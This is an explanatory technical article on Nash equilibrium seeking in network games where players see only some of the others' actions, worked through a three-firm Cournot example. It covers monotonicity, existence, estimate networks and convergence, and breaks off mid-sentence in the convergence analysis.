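# Nash equilibrium on networks when players see only some of the others' actions

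## The game, the network and what each player can see

Game theory studies situations in which several players each choose an action and each player's result also depends on what the others choose. Its best-known solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own action. Players on a network often see only some of the others' actions, but most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium assume that they see all of them. For example, a car may exchange data with nearby vehicles while its travel time depends on traffic across the city, and a firm may hear the production plans of a few partners while the price it gets depends on the whole industry.

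Control engineers use the term partial-decision information for games in which each player knows its own cost function but cannot observe all the others' actions. This happens when nobody collects and broadcasts the missing data. Bianchi (2023), in *Equilibrium seeking in games under partial-decision information*, gives several reasons why there may be no central collector, including the cost of bandwidth, players' reluctance to share private data, and the deregulation of markets. Bianchi's examples include wireless devices that must pick vacant channels and local power grids that trade electricity with one another. Rate control in wireless networks is another example. Ye, Han and Ding (2023), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Games With Partial Decision Information*, work through a network of mobile sensors and the control of energy consumption in smart grids.

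Economists first studied the problem in repeated games. In *Repeated proximity games* (1998), Renault and Tomala let each player observe the moves of a fixed set of others, and asked when the players can still sustain the full range of reasonable payoffs over many rounds. Engineers later looked for procedures that lead players to an equilibrium. In *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs* (2016), Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag noted that almost all earlier work on computing equilibria let every player see the total of everyone's actions, and replaced that assumption with messages between neighbours. In *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information via the Alternating Direction Method* (2017), Salehisadaghiani, Shi and Pavel still wrote that researchers had begun to consider this kind of exchange only very recently, citing papers from 2015 and 2016.

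The field has grown quickly since. Yi, Lei and colleagues, in *A Survey on Noncooperative Games and Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, count it among the frontier topics of control research. Two papers from 2026 study harder cases. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* treats players that are physical systems with unknown dynamics. *Safe Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking via Control Barrier Functions* treats players who must respect constraints while they search for the equilibrium, when wrong estimates could lead them to break those constraints.

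### Three firms and their equilibrium

Let there be N players. Player i chooses an action xᵢ from a set Ωᵢ of permitted ones, and x₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone else. The player's cost is Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), a number it wants to keep low. (Profit fits the same scheme, with cost equal to minus profit.) The action that makes Jᵢ smallest for given x₋ᵢ is player i's best response. At a Nash equilibrium x⋆ every player's action is a best response to the rest:

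Jᵢ(xᵢ⋆, x₋ᵢ⋆) ≤ Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ⋆) for every xᵢ in Ωᵢ and every player i.

The example from here on is Cournot competition among three firms that sell the same good. Firm i brings a quantity xᵢ between 0 and 12 to market. The price is 12 − X, where X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is the total quantity, and production is free, so firm i earns xᵢ(12 − X). The price can be negative, as if the firms had to pay to remove a glut. The model has no price floor at zero, although one would look more natural, because a floor would allow odd equilibria such as (12, 12, 12), where the price is zero and no firm can raise it alone.

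With the other two quantities fixed, firm 1's profit x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is a downward-opening parabola in x₁ with its peak at x₁ = (12 − x₂ − x₃)/2. If the other two firms together produce more than 12, firm 1 does best to produce nothing. For all three firms to be at their peaks, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ must equal 12, and the corresponding equations must hold for firms 2 and 3. These equations simplify to xᵢ = 12 − X, so the three quantities are equal, and 4xᵢ = 12 gives the equilibrium (3, 3, 3). The price is then 3 and each firm earns 9. If one firm alone changes its quantity to 2 or 4, it earns 8.

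The firms could do better together. If each produced 2, the price would be 6 and every firm would earn 12. But (2, 2, 2) is not an equilibrium, because a firm that switched to 4 while the others stayed at 2 would earn 16.

### Slopes, and the conditions on them

A firm need not solve for its best response outright. It can look at the slope of its cost with respect to its own quantity and move downhill. For firm 1, whose cost is −x₁(12 − X), that slope is 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 12. The vector that collects every player's slope of its own cost with respect to its own action is the pseudo-gradient:

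F(x) = (∂J₁/∂x₁, …, ∂J_N/∂x_N).

F is called a pseudo-gradient because each entry comes from a different cost function, and in general no single function has F as its gradient. In the example, F(x) = Ax − (12, 12, 12), where A is the identity matrix plus the matrix of all ones, so its rows are (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2).

At (3, 3, 3) all three slopes are zero. That test fails, though, when an equilibrium action sits at the edge of what a player may do. Suppose firm 3's plant could make at most 2. Firms 1 and 2 would then produce 10/3 each, and firm 3 would produce 2 with a slope of −4/3: more output would still lower its cost, but the plant has no more to give. A condition that covers both cases is the variational inequality

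⟨x − x⋆, F(x⋆)⟩ ≥ 0 for every permitted x,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product (multiply entry by entry, then add). If every action set is an interval and every cost is convex in the player's own action, meaning that it curves upward or runs straight, the solutions of this inequality are exactly the Nash equilibria. To see why, take an x that differs from x⋆ in player i's entry alone. The inequality shrinks to player i's own condition for a minimum, namely that no permitted change of xᵢ leads downhill, and convexity makes this condition sufficient. In the other direction, adding up the players' separate conditions gives the inequality back.

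Whether downhill steps lead anywhere depends on how F changes from one point to another. F is monotone if

⟨x − y, F(x) − F(y)⟩ ≥ 0 for all x and y,

and strictly monotone if the left side is positive whenever x and y differ. It is strongly monotone, with constant μ > 0, if the left side is at least μ‖x − y‖², where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between the two points. Gadjov and Pavel (2017), in *A Passivity-Based Approach to Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Networks*, explain the terms by analogy: a differentiable function is convex exactly when its gradient is monotone, and monotonicity does for variational inequalities what convexity does for optimisation. Already the strict version rules out a second equilibrium. The strong version adds a guaranteed minimum pull back towards the one there is.

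A further condition, Lipschitz continuity, limits how quickly the slopes can change. F is Lipschitz continuous with constant ℓ if ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ ℓ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Both constants are easy to find for the three firms. If two output plans differ by a vector d, the slopes differ by Ad, and

⟨d, Ad⟩ = ‖d‖² + (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)².

The right side is never less than ‖d‖², so F is strongly monotone with μ = 1. No larger constant works, because the squared sum vanishes when one firm's increase offsets another's cut. The slopes change fastest when all the firms move together. If each adds one unit, each slope rises by 4, so ℓ = 4. The eigenvalues of A are 1, 1 and 4, so μ is the smallest and ℓ is the largest. Their ratio γ = ℓ/μ, the condition number, is 4. A large γ means slow convergence, because a step short enough to be safe in the steep direction makes little progress in the flat one.

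### The firms on a line

A graph is a set of points, here the players, with links between some pairs. It is connected if a path of links joins every pair. If the three firms are on the line 1–2–3, firm 2 deals with both of the others, but firms 1 and 3 don't deal with each other. The line is still connected because a path through firm 2 joins them, so news of firm 3 can reach firm 1.

How well a graph spreads news is something its Laplacian matrix L measures. The diagonal of L holds each player's number of neighbours. Off the diagonal stands −1 for a linked pair and 0 for any other. For the line, the rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Now let each firm hold a number zᵢ, say its guess at some quantity that none of them knows. Then

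⟨z, Lz⟩ = (z₁ − z₂)² + (z₂ − z₃)²,

which is the squared disagreement summed over the links. On a connected graph it is zero only when all the guesses coincide.

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, which corresponds to full agreement, 1 and 3. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂ = 1, is called the algebraic connectivity. It corresponds to the pattern (1, 0, −1), in which the two end firms disagree and the middle firm is halfway between them, so each link spans only half of the gap. If every firm continuously moves its guess towards its neighbours' at a rate equal to the sum of the differences, this pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−λ₂t), more slowly than any other disagreement. Adding a direct link between firms 1 and 3 would raise λ₂ to 3. Removing the link between firms 2 and 3 would instead lower it to 0, and firm 3 could then disagree with the others for ever.

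### Whose actions matter, who talks and who sees

In this literature, "network" can refer to several relations, and results that look alike can rest on different ones. The dependence graph shows whose actions affect whose cost. Salehisadaghiani and Pavel (2017), in *A Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Networked Graphical Games*, call it the interference graph. For the three firms, it is the full triangle, since every unit any firm sells lowers the common price. The communication graph shows which players can send each other messages, and the observation graph shows whose actions a player can see without relying on a message.

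In the example, the line determines both whose actions each firm sees and which firms it can exchange messages with. Firm 1 sees x₂ and can exchange messages with firm 2, so it can check what firm 2 reports about x₂, but it has to rely on firm 2's report of x₃.

Koshal and colleagues use separate networks for communication and for the locations of plants and markets in their version of Cournot competition, where six firms sell at several locations. One firm exchanges information with the other five, which exchange information with nobody else. The communication links may change from round to round, while the physical layout stays fixed. In Benso's *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), by contrast, one network determines both whose moves a player observes and whom it can write to, while payoffs may depend on everyone's actions. Nava's *Repeated Games and Networks*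 (2015) takes as the baseline for repeated games a network on which players affect and observe only their neighbours. It mentions as a departure the case where everyone affects everyone but each player sees only some of the others' actions, which is the case of the three firms.

A connected communication graph does not guarantee that players learn the actions they need to know, as a four-player example from Salehisadaghiani and Pavel shows. To save memory and messages, each player stores and passes on estimates only of actions that affect its own cost. Player 3's cost depends on player 4's action, and the only route between them runs through players 2 and 1. Player 2's cost does not depend on player 4's action, so player 2 keeps no estimate of it to pass on, and player 3 never learns it. The two researchers therefore require a path of at most two links between any two players who affect each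 other. The three firms would meet this condition, since firm 2 needs to know x₁ and x₃ itself and can relay both.

Another solution is to let some players store information they don't need themselves. Bianchi and Grammatico (2022), in *The END*, take the communication and interference graphs as given and add an estimate graph, which records who estimates what and which the designer can choose. In many games, players can keep very few estimates. A Cournot firm's slope is xᵢ + X − 12, so a good estimate of total output X would serve it as well as a list of every firm's output. Koshal and colleagues use this fact for all games in which the other players' actions affect a player only through a total.

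### What a player does not know

A player may lack other information besides its rivals' current actions, and the usual terms for these gaps can be confusing. Gadjov and Pavel call information complete when each player knows everyone's cost functions and possible actions. A player can then calculate an equilibrium without observing the others. For example, if firm 1 knew that its two rivals also produce at no cost, it could calculate (3, 3, 3). Information is incomplete when players do not know one another's costs. Gadjov and Pavel still call it "perfect" if each player sees what all the others do, although elsewhere in game theory "perfect information" usually describes games in which players move in turn and know every earlier move. Salehisadaghiani and colleagues use "partial-decision information" to mean that players know neither the others' costs nor all of their actions.

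| What firm 1 has | Name of the setting | What firm 1 can do |
|---|---|---|
| All three cost functions | Complete information | Calculate (3, 3, 3) alone |
| Its own cost function, x₂ and x₃ | Incomplete information, full observation | Compute its slope and adjust |
| Its own cost function, x₂ and messages from firm 2 | Partial-decision information | Compute its slope once it has an estimate of x₃ |
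| Only its own profit after each try | Payoff-based learning | Try out quantities and compare the results |

The last row matters because if firm 1 saw the market price p after each round, it could calculate x₃ as 12 − p − x₁ − x₂. It could also use its own profit, since profit divided by x₁ is the price. Bianchi's definition therefore assumes that a player knows the formula for its cost but cannot measure the cost itself. In this example, the firms settle their quantities through rounds of messages before any goods reach the market. If players do receive some feedback of this kind, one may instead look for a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does its best given beliefs that nothing it observes contradicts.

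Players may also lack knowledge of the network itself. A player who knows its own cost function knows whose actions affect it, but it may not know who communicates with whom beyond its own neighbours. *Estimating Local Interactions Among Many Agents Who Observe Their Neighbors* (2017) distinguishes a payoff graph from an information graph. No agent needs to know all of either graph, but each knows part of its surroundings, including who affects the agents that affect it. The agents observe each other's personal characteristics, not actions. In the repeated games that Nava surveys, players who know only their own neighbourhood start with a shared prior belief about the network and update it by Bayes' rule. *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (2018) goes furthest, since a player may not know that the quantity it responds to is a weighted sum of its neighbours' activities.

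Even if firm 1 knows the demand curve, its own costs and the whole line 1–2–3, it cannot compute its slope, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 12, because it does not see x₃. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* makes the same point for general quadratic costs, where a player may need estimates of the decisions of players it has no link to. Replacing the true actions in the pseudo-gradient with each player's estimates gives the extended pseudo-gradient, and the two can differ even at the equilibrium. Suppose all three firms produce 3, but firm 1 believes that firm 3 produces 5. Firm 1 then computes a slope of 2 when the true slope is 0, and it cuts its output.

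## Whether an equilibrium exists does not depend on what players see

Although firm 1 cannot compute its slope, (3, 3, 3) is still the equilibrium. The inequality that defines a Nash equilibrium compares a player's cost at the true actions with its cost after changing only its own action, so it does not depend on what the player knows. The usual existence proof does not use what players observe either.

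### The existence argument

The proof is much older than the research on networks. Debreu (1975) traces its main tool to a lemma that John von Neumann proved in 1937 for a model of economic growth. Shizuo Kakutani turned the lemma into a fixed-point theorem in 1941, and Nash was the first to apply it to a problem of social equilibrium, in 1950. Gérard Debreu and Irving Glicksberg each extended Nash's result in 1952. Salehisadaghiani and colleagues cite all three for the premises that papers on partial-decision information still use:

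- Each action set Ωᵢ is non-empty, convex and compact. When actions are single numbers, this means a closed interval of finite length.
- Each cost Jᵢ is continuous in all the actions together.
- Each cost Jᵢ is convex in player i's own action, whatever the others do.

For any vector x of actions, let B(x) be the set of vectors in which every player's entry is a best response to x. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its minimum, so every player has at least one best response and B(x) is not empty. Because costs are convex in the player's own action, everything between two best responses is also a best response, so B(x) is convex. By continuity, if a sequence of action vectors approaches x, and best responses to them approach y, then y is a best response to x. Kakutani's theorem applies to any map with these properties from a compact convex set to its own subsets, and guarantees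 a point x in B(x), so x is a Nash equilibrium.

If each cost is strictly convex in the player's own action, each player has only one best response and B is an ordinary continuous function. Gadjov and Pavel note that Brouwer's older theorem is then enough to show that an equilibrium exists. This holds for the three firms, whose profit curves each have a single peak.

None of the premises concerns what players see. The action sets and cost functions determine B, and B determines the equilibria. Two games with the same players, action sets and costs therefore have the same equilibria, even if players see all of the others' actions in one game and none in the other.

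### What goes wrong without each premise

Suppose the firms could produce any quantity and sell it at a fixed price of 6. Each firm would always want to produce more, so no best response would exist. Gadjov and Pavel allow unbounded actions if each player's cost is strictly convex in its own action and grows without limit as that action does. Each player then has a best response, but there may still be no equilibrium. If J₁ = (x₁ − x₂ − 1)² and J₂ = (x₂ − x₁ − 1)², each player wants to be exactly one above the other, and no pair of numbers satisfies both. Strong monotonicity of the pseudo-gradient rules out games like this one.

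Continuity matters too. If the state fines any firm 100 for producing 3 or more, no equilibrium exists. No firm can earn more than 36, so in an equilibrium all three would produce less than 3. But then any two firms together would produce less than 6, and the third firm's profit would peak at a quantity above 3. That firm could always earn more by moving closer to 3, because there is no largest number below 3. If the fine applied only to quantities above 3, costs would still jump, but (3, 3, 3) would remain an equilibrium, so the premises are sufficient for existence but not necessary.

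A two-player game shows that convex costs do not guarantee an equilibrium when the action sets are not convex. Player 1 has the cost (x₁ − x₂)² and wants to match player 2, while player 2 has the cost (x₁ + x₂ − 1)² and wants to choose 1 − x₁. If each may choose only 0 or 1, one of them wants to switch whatever the pair of choices. If each may choose any number from 0 to 1, with the same costs, neither wants to switch when both choose 1/2.

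Now let player 2's cost be −(x₁ − x₂)², so that it wants to be far from player 1. This cost curves downward in x₂, and there is again no equilibrium, even though players can choose any number in the interval. If the two numbers are equal, player 2 can lower its cost by moving away, and if they differ, player 1 can lower its cost by moving to player 2's number.

An equilibrium does exist if players can randomise. If player 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, player 1 does best at 1/2, and against 1/2 player 2 does equally well at 0 and 1. Glicksberg's theorem covers such cases because it requires compact convex action sets and continuous payoffs, but not convexity in the player's own action. *Competitive Pricing Using Model-Based Bandits* applies the theorem to a game in which agents quote profit margins within fixed bounds, and shows that at least one equilibrium exists, possibly with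 randomisation.

### One equilibrium or several

The conditions that guarantee an equilibrium also allow there to be many. For example, if two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 1 and each has the cost (x₁ − x₂)², every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium.

A single equilibrium follows if the pseudo-gradient F is strictly monotone. Suppose x and y were two different equilibria. The variational inequality at x, tested against y, gives ⟨y − x, F(x)⟩ ≥ 0. The inequality at y, tested against x, gives ⟨x − y, F(y)⟩ ≥ 0. Adding the two gives

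⟨x − y, F(x) − F(y)⟩ ≤ 0,

but strict monotonicity requires the left side to be positive whenever x and y differ. So there cannot be two. J. B. Rosen proved a slightly more general result in 1965, which allows each player's slope to carry its own positive weight. The three firms have a strongly monotone F, so (3, 3, 3) is their only equilibrium. This condition, too, concerns the costs and the action sets alone.

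### When observation becomes part of the game

The argument covers games in which everyone acts once and at the same time. If firms 2 and 3 saw firm 1's quantity x₁ before choosing their own, each of their strategies would be a rule for responding to x₁ instead of a single number. Each would produce (12 − x₁)/3. Firm 1 would foresee this and produce 6, the others would produce 2 each, and firm 1 would earn 12 instead of 9. Observation changes the result here because it changes which strategies the players can choose. Repeated play has the same effect on a larger scale.

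What players see can also affect their payoffs. *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games* (Collins, Hill and Brown, 2026) studies teams of autonomous agents, such as aerial vehicles in disaster response, in which each agent picks one task. An agent's payoff is the value of its task if no agent it hears from has picked the same one, and zero otherwise. This game always has an equilibrium with full communication, but may have none when some links are missing.

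In their example, three agents are arranged in a ring. Agent 2 hears from agent 1, agent 3 from agent 2, and agent 1 from agent 3. Each wants the task worth 0.9 unless the agent it hears from has taken it. If agent 1 takes it, agent 2 chooses another task. Agent 3 hears only about agent 2's choice, so it also takes the 0.9 task, and agent 1 then leaves it. Agent 2 now takes the task, so agent 3 leaves it, agent 1 takes it again, and the cycle repeats.

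Extra links can also add equilibria. In an example with four agents, Collins and colleagues find a sparse network with a single equilibrium, in which the agents cover tasks worth 3 in total. Adding one link creates a second equilibrium, in which two agents pick the same task and the total falls to 2.4.

These results are compatible with the existence theorem because the network is part of the payoff formula, so each new network defines a new game. Suppose, in the three-firm example, that firm 1's profit were x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂), as if firm 3 did not exist, and that firm 3's profit likewise ignored firm 1. The equilibrium on the line would then be (6, 0, 6). In the actual market, that output drives the price to 0, and firm 1 could earn 9 by cutting its quantity to 3. Under partial-decision information, the network affects which actions players can see but leaves their true costs unchanged.

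### Agreement between neighbours as a condition

An equilibrium that exists may still be of little use to players who cannot compute their slopes. The standard remedy is to restate the problem so that each player works only with what it holds and what its neighbours send. Player i keeps an estimate vector vᵢ, a list with one entry for every player. The entry vᵢⱼ is player i's estimate of player j's action, and vᵢᵢ is simply xᵢ, since a player knows what it does itself. Salehisadaghiani and colleagues then look for estimate vectors that meet two conditions:

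1. vᵢ = vⱼ whenever players i and j share a communication link.
2. For every player i, the action xᵢ minimises Jᵢ over Ωᵢ when the others act as vᵢ lists them.

In the second condition, player i minimises over its own action only. If it could adjust the whole list, firm 1 would enter 0 for both rivals, produce 6 and expect a profit of 36. Player i must also ignore the first condition when it considers changing its action. Otherwise, firm 1 could never move away from the output that firm 2 has listed for it, and any shared list would count as a solution, including (2, 2, 2). Salehisadaghiani and colleagues show that the effect of the agreement constraints on each player's action is exactly zero once their procedure converges.

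When the communication graph is connected, a state satisfies both conditions if and only if all players hold the same Nash equilibrium.

- Take any two players. A path of links joins them, and the estimate vectors at the two ends of each link are equal. Following the path, the two players' vectors are equal as well, so all players hold one common list v.
- Entry j of the common list is also entry j of player j's own list, which is its true action. So v is the vector of true actions. *Safe Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking via Control Barrier Functions* relies on this fact when it replaces true actions with estimates in the slopes.
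- The second condition now makes each player's true action a best response to the others' true actions, so v is a Nash equilibrium.

Conversely, if x⋆ is a Nash equilibrium, we can give every player the list x⋆. Neighbours then agree because all the lists are the same, and the second condition holds by the definition of Nash equilibrium.

This proof uses neither convexity nor uniqueness. If a game has several equilibria, each corresponds to one solution, and agreement prevents two players from settling on different equilibria.

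For the three firms, the restated problem has nine unknowns: three actions and six estimates of other firms' actions. Each link requires three pairs of entries to match, so the line's two links give six equations. Setting each firm's slope to zero gives the other three. The nine equations have one solution, in which every firm's list is (3, 3, 3). Firms 1 and 3 never compare their lists, but the lists agree because both must match firm 2's.

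### Cutting firm 3 off

Without the link between firms 2 and 3, only six equations remain for nine unknowns, which leaves three numbers free: the estimate of x₃ that firms 1 and 2 share, and firm 3's estimates of x₁ and x₂.

Suppose firms 1 and 2 believe that firm 3 produces nothing, so they behave like a two-firm industry and produce 4 each. Firm 3 believes that its rivals produce 3 each, and its best response is to produce 3. Both conditions hold, since the two remaining neighbours agree and every firm does its best given its list. But the quantities (4, 4, 3) add up to 11, so the price is 1 instead of the price of 4 that firms 1 and 2 expected.

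This is not a Nash equilibrium, because Firm 1 and Firm 3 could each earn more by producing less. If Firm 1 cut its output to 2.5, the price would rise to 2.5 and its profit would rise from 4 to 6.25. If Firm 3 cut its output from 3 to 2, its profit would rise from 3 to 4. But neither firm has any reason to cut its output as long as no message or market price contradicts its list, so the state is a self-confirming equilibrium.

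The game still has its equilibrium at (3, 3, 3), and the separated firms would reach it if their beliefs were right. They would reach it even if firm 3 believed that its rivals made 1 and 5, because only the sum matters to firm 3. Without a path between the two groups, however, nothing corrects wrong beliefs. This is why work on partial-decision information routinely assumes a connected graph, including *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026).

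### When each cost depends on few players

If every player keeps a full list, the number of estimates grows quickly with the number of players. Suppose 100 firms stand in a row and each is affected only by the firms next to it. With full lists, they would store 9,900 estimates of one another's actions, but they need only 198 to compute their slopes. If each player keeps only the estimates it needs, however, some information may never reach the players who need it, as in the four-player example.

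*Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Non-doubly Stochastic Communication Weight Matrix* (Salehisadaghiani and Pavel, 2016) gives a condition on the links that avoids this when messages may travel one way only. In the dependence graph, an arrow from i to l means that i's action affects l's cost. If there are also arrows from i to j and from j to l, the direct message link from i to l is unnecessary, because player j needs xᵢ for its own cost and so keeps an estimate of xᵢ that it can send to l. Removing the arrows that have such a detour leaves what the paper calls a transitive reduction of the dependence graph. The communication graph must contain this reduction and may not have links outside the dependence graph.

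The arrows have to be removed one at a time. In the triangle of the three firms, every arrow has a detour through the third firm, so removing them all at once would leave no links. If the arrows between firms 1 and 3 are removed first, the other arrows no longer have detours, so they stay and form the line 1–2–3.

Salehisadaghiani and Pavel apply the condition to five users of a social network who decide how much to post. A user's cost depends on the users it follows and on the others its followers follow, who compete for the same attention. The follower network also carries the messages, and it satisfies the condition. At the equilibrium, the user with three followers posts 2.24 units and the one with two followers posts 0.42. The other three, with one follower each, post 0.14 or nothing.

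This condition, too, requires players who affect each other to be at most two links apart. Bianchi and Grammatico remove that limit with Estimation Network Design. For each action xₚ, the designer chooses which players keep an estimate of it and which existing communication links they use to share it. Every player whose cost depends on xₚ must keep an estimate. There must also be a path from player p to every other player who keeps one, passing only through players who do.

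The last requirement plays the role that connectedness played for full lists. If all players who hold xₚ agree on its value, that value is correct, because player p is one of them. When this is true for every action, each player computes its slope from correct values, and the argument for full lists still applies. In the four-player example, it is enough for player 2 to store an estimate of x₄, even though it does not need one itself. This completes the chain from player 4 through players 1 and 2 to player 3.

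Choosing the holders is itself an optimisation problem. To deliver an action over as few links as possible, the designer has to find a Steiner tree, the smallest set of links that joins a given group of points, possibly by way of others. In one of Bianchi and Grammatico's examples, agents 1 and 4 need a variable and agent 3 does not, but agent 3 must carry it because the value cannot otherwise reach agent 4. Finding the smallest tree is computationally hard in general, but any choice that meets the requirements gives the right equilibrium. In a test on allocating data rates in a network, Bianchi and Grammatico report needing much less communication and memory than with full lists.

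Each action has its own delivery graph, so the framework also covers games in which players see some actions and estimate others. If everyone who needs an action receives it directly from its owner, their estimates equal its true value. If this holds for all actions, the game has full observation. The three-firm game is in between, because each end firm sees one rival's action and estimates the other's. The firms cannot leave out any estimates, because every firm's cost depends on every quantity.

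## Why partial observation can break convergence

Players who know only their own costs still have to find the equilibrium. The simplest procedure is gradient play, in which each player keeps moving its action downhill on its own cost, at a speed equal to the slope. If everyone sees every action, the players together follow dx/dt = −F(x). Gadjov and Pavel give a short proof that this leads to the equilibrium. Let V = ½‖x − x⋆‖² be half the squared distance to it, and suppose the equilibrium lies inside the action sets, so that F(x⋆) = 0. Then

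dV/dt = −⟨x − x⋆, F(x) − F(x⋆)⟩ ≤ −μ‖x − x⋆‖² = −2μV.

The inequality is the definition of strong monotonicity, and it makes the distance to the equilibrium shrink at least as fast as e^(−μt). If an equilibrium action is at the edge of its interval, players stop at the edge, and the same bound holds.

For the three firms, μ is 1. If they start at (5, 3, 1), their slopes are 2, 0 and −2, and the distance to (3, 3, 3) shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). If they start at (4, 4, 4), every slope is 4 and the distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−4t).

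### Slopes computed from estimates

Firm 1 does not see x₃, so it can only compute its slope at its own estimate vector v₁. The extended pseudo-gradient collects the slopes that all players compute in this way:

𝐅(v) = (∂J₁/∂x₁ at v₁, …, ∂J_N/∂x_N at v_N),

where v stands for all N lists together. Firm 1's entry is 2x₁ + v₁₂ + v₁₃ − 12. When every list equals the vector x of true actions, 𝐅(v) = F(x). Away from such points, 𝐅 need not be monotone even if F is strongly monotone.

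The lists contain N² numbers but there are only N slopes, so we have to decide which number each slope goes with. Player i's slope tells it how to change xᵢ and nothing else. Monotonicity of the extended map therefore means that, for any two collections of lists v and w,

Σᵢ (vᵢᵢ − wᵢᵢ)(𝐅ᵢ(v) − 𝐅ᵢ(w)) ≥ 0.

Now suppose only firm 1's list changes. Its own output rises by 1, and its estimate of each rival's output falls by 2. Its slope changes by 2 − 4 = −2, and multiplying this by the change in its output gives −2. The other firms' unchanged lists add nothing, so the sum is negative.

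If the three outputs had really changed by (1, −2, −2), firm 1 would still have contributed −2. But the slopes of firms 2 and 3 would each have fallen by 5 and their outputs by 2, so each of them would have contributed 10, making the sum 18. When the changes exist only in firm 1's estimates, those two positive terms are missing.

Bianchi proves that if the extended map is continuous and monotone, no player's slope depends on the others' actions. A continuous extended map therefore fails to be monotone in any game where some player's slope does depend on them. Suppose some change in the others' actions would lower player i's slope. If player i's estimate of their actions changes in that way, and player i raises its own action by an amount too small to undo the fall, then its action goes up while its slope goes down. The product of the two changes is negative, which violates monotonicity. Bianchi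 and Grammatico (2020), in *Fully distributed Nash equilibrium seeking over time-varying communication networks*, call this loss of monotonicity the main technical difficulty of partial-decision information.

The difficulty does not arise in distributed optimisation, where agents on a network minimise the sum of their costs and each holds a copy of the whole plan. Suppose the three firms formed a cartel and each was assigned a third of the joint cost −X(12 − X). Each share is (X² − 12X)/3, and its slope with respect to any of the three outputs is (2X − 12)/3. If firm 1's copy of the plan changes by (1, −2, −2), total output X falls by 3 and each slope falls by 2. Multiplying the change in firm 1's own output by the change in its slope again gives −2. But a cartel member chooses the whole plan, so the other two outputs also count, and they contribute 4 each, which brings the sum to 6.

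If each agent's cost is convex in the whole plan, each agent's sum is non-negative by itself, whatever copies the others hold. Salehisadaghiani and colleagues point out that monotonicity then carries over automatically to the space of copies. This remedy is not available in a game, because each player may minimise only over its own action.

### When each player follows old news

Without monotonicity the proof fails, but the players may still converge. Whether they do depends on the game and on how they update their estimates. Gadjov and Pavel let each player's list drift towards its neighbours' lists while its own action also moves downhill:

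dvᵢ/dt = −𝐅ᵢ(v)eᵢ − c₀ Σⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ).

The sum runs over player i's neighbours, and eᵢ is the list with 1 in entry i and 0 elsewhere, so the slope affects only the player's own action. The number c₀ is the strength of the pull between neighbours and equals 1 in the basic version. The pull also moves the player's own action towards what the neighbours believe it to be.

A two-player game shows how convergence can fail. Let J₁ = ½x₁² + 5x₁x₂ and J₂ = ½x₂² − 5x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ can be any real numbers. Player 1's best response is −5x₂ and player 2's is 5x₁, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0). The slope of each player's cost in its own action is x₁ + 5x₂ for player 1 and x₂ − 5x₁ for player 2. When we multiply each player's change in slope by its change in action and add the products, the terms with 5 cancel. F is therefore strongly monotone with μ = 1, as it is for the three firms. If the players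 see each other's actions, they spiral into the equilibrium and their distance from it shrinks like e^(−t).

Now suppose that they only exchange messages, with c₀ = 1. Each player's estimate trails behind the other's action, so each responds to where the other was a moment ago. Solving the four linear equations shows that the distance now grows, roughly like e^(0.29t). A pull stronger than about 5.2 restores convergence. (So does one weaker than about 0.05, because the actions then settle before the estimates have moved much.)

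By contrast, the three firms converge on any connected network and with any positive c₀, as long as their outputs stay within the permitted range. They converge because the matrix A in their slopes is symmetric, meaning each firm's output affects a rival's slope exactly as much as the rival's output affects its own. Partial observation still slows convergence. On the line with c₀ = 1, the slowest part of the error shrinks like e^(−0.12t), compared with e^(−t) under full observation.

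Gadjov and Pavel simulated eight firms in a market where the price is 600 minus the sum of the squared outputs. The simulation converged with a randomly generated network (λ₂ = 1.67) but not with a ring (λ₂ ≈ 0.59).

### Pulling the estimates together

The usual fix is to make the pull strong enough and include it in the map whose monotonicity we test. When only firm 1's list changes, by (1, −2, −2), it moves a squared distance of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 from firm 2's list. On the line, this adds 9c₀ to the sum, making it −2 + 9c₀, which is nonnegative when c₀ is at least 2/9.

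Other changes require a stronger pull. Suppose the three lists change by (3, −2, −7), (5, 0, −5) and (7, 2, −3). Firms 1 and 3 then contribute −9 each to the sum, and firm 2 contributes nothing. Neighbouring lists now differ by 2 in every entry, so the pull adds 12c₀ for each of the two links. The sum is −18 + 24c₀, which is non-negative only if c₀ is at least 3/4. This is the strongest pull that any change of lists on the line requires.

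For general games, Salehisadaghiani and colleagues split the lists into two parts. In the consensus part, every player holds the same list, the average v̄ of all the lists. The complement is each player's departure from that average. The pull has no effect on the consensus part, because identical lists have no differences to reduce, but 𝐅 coincides with F there and is strongly monotone. Off consensus, the slopes may contribute negative amounts, but the pull does have an effect there.

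Compare the lists v with a state w in which everyone holds the same list y. Let p be the distance from v̄ to y, and let q be the size of the departures from the average. The sum, now including the pull, is at least

μp² − (θ + θ₀)pq − θq² + c₀λ₂q².

Here μ is the strong monotonicity constant of F, θ₀ is its Lipschitz constant (the ℓ of the three firms), θ is the Lipschitz constant of 𝐅, and λ₂ is the algebraic connectivity of the communication graph. The first term comes from the strong monotonicity of F on the consensus part. The departures from the average can change the slopes by up to θq. When these changes multiply the two parts of the actions, they subtract at most θpq and θq². The difference between v̄ and y changes the slopes by up to θ₀p, and when this change multiplies the departures, it subtracts at most θ₀pq. The last term is the least that the pull can add.

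This expression is positive whenever p and q are not both zero, provided that

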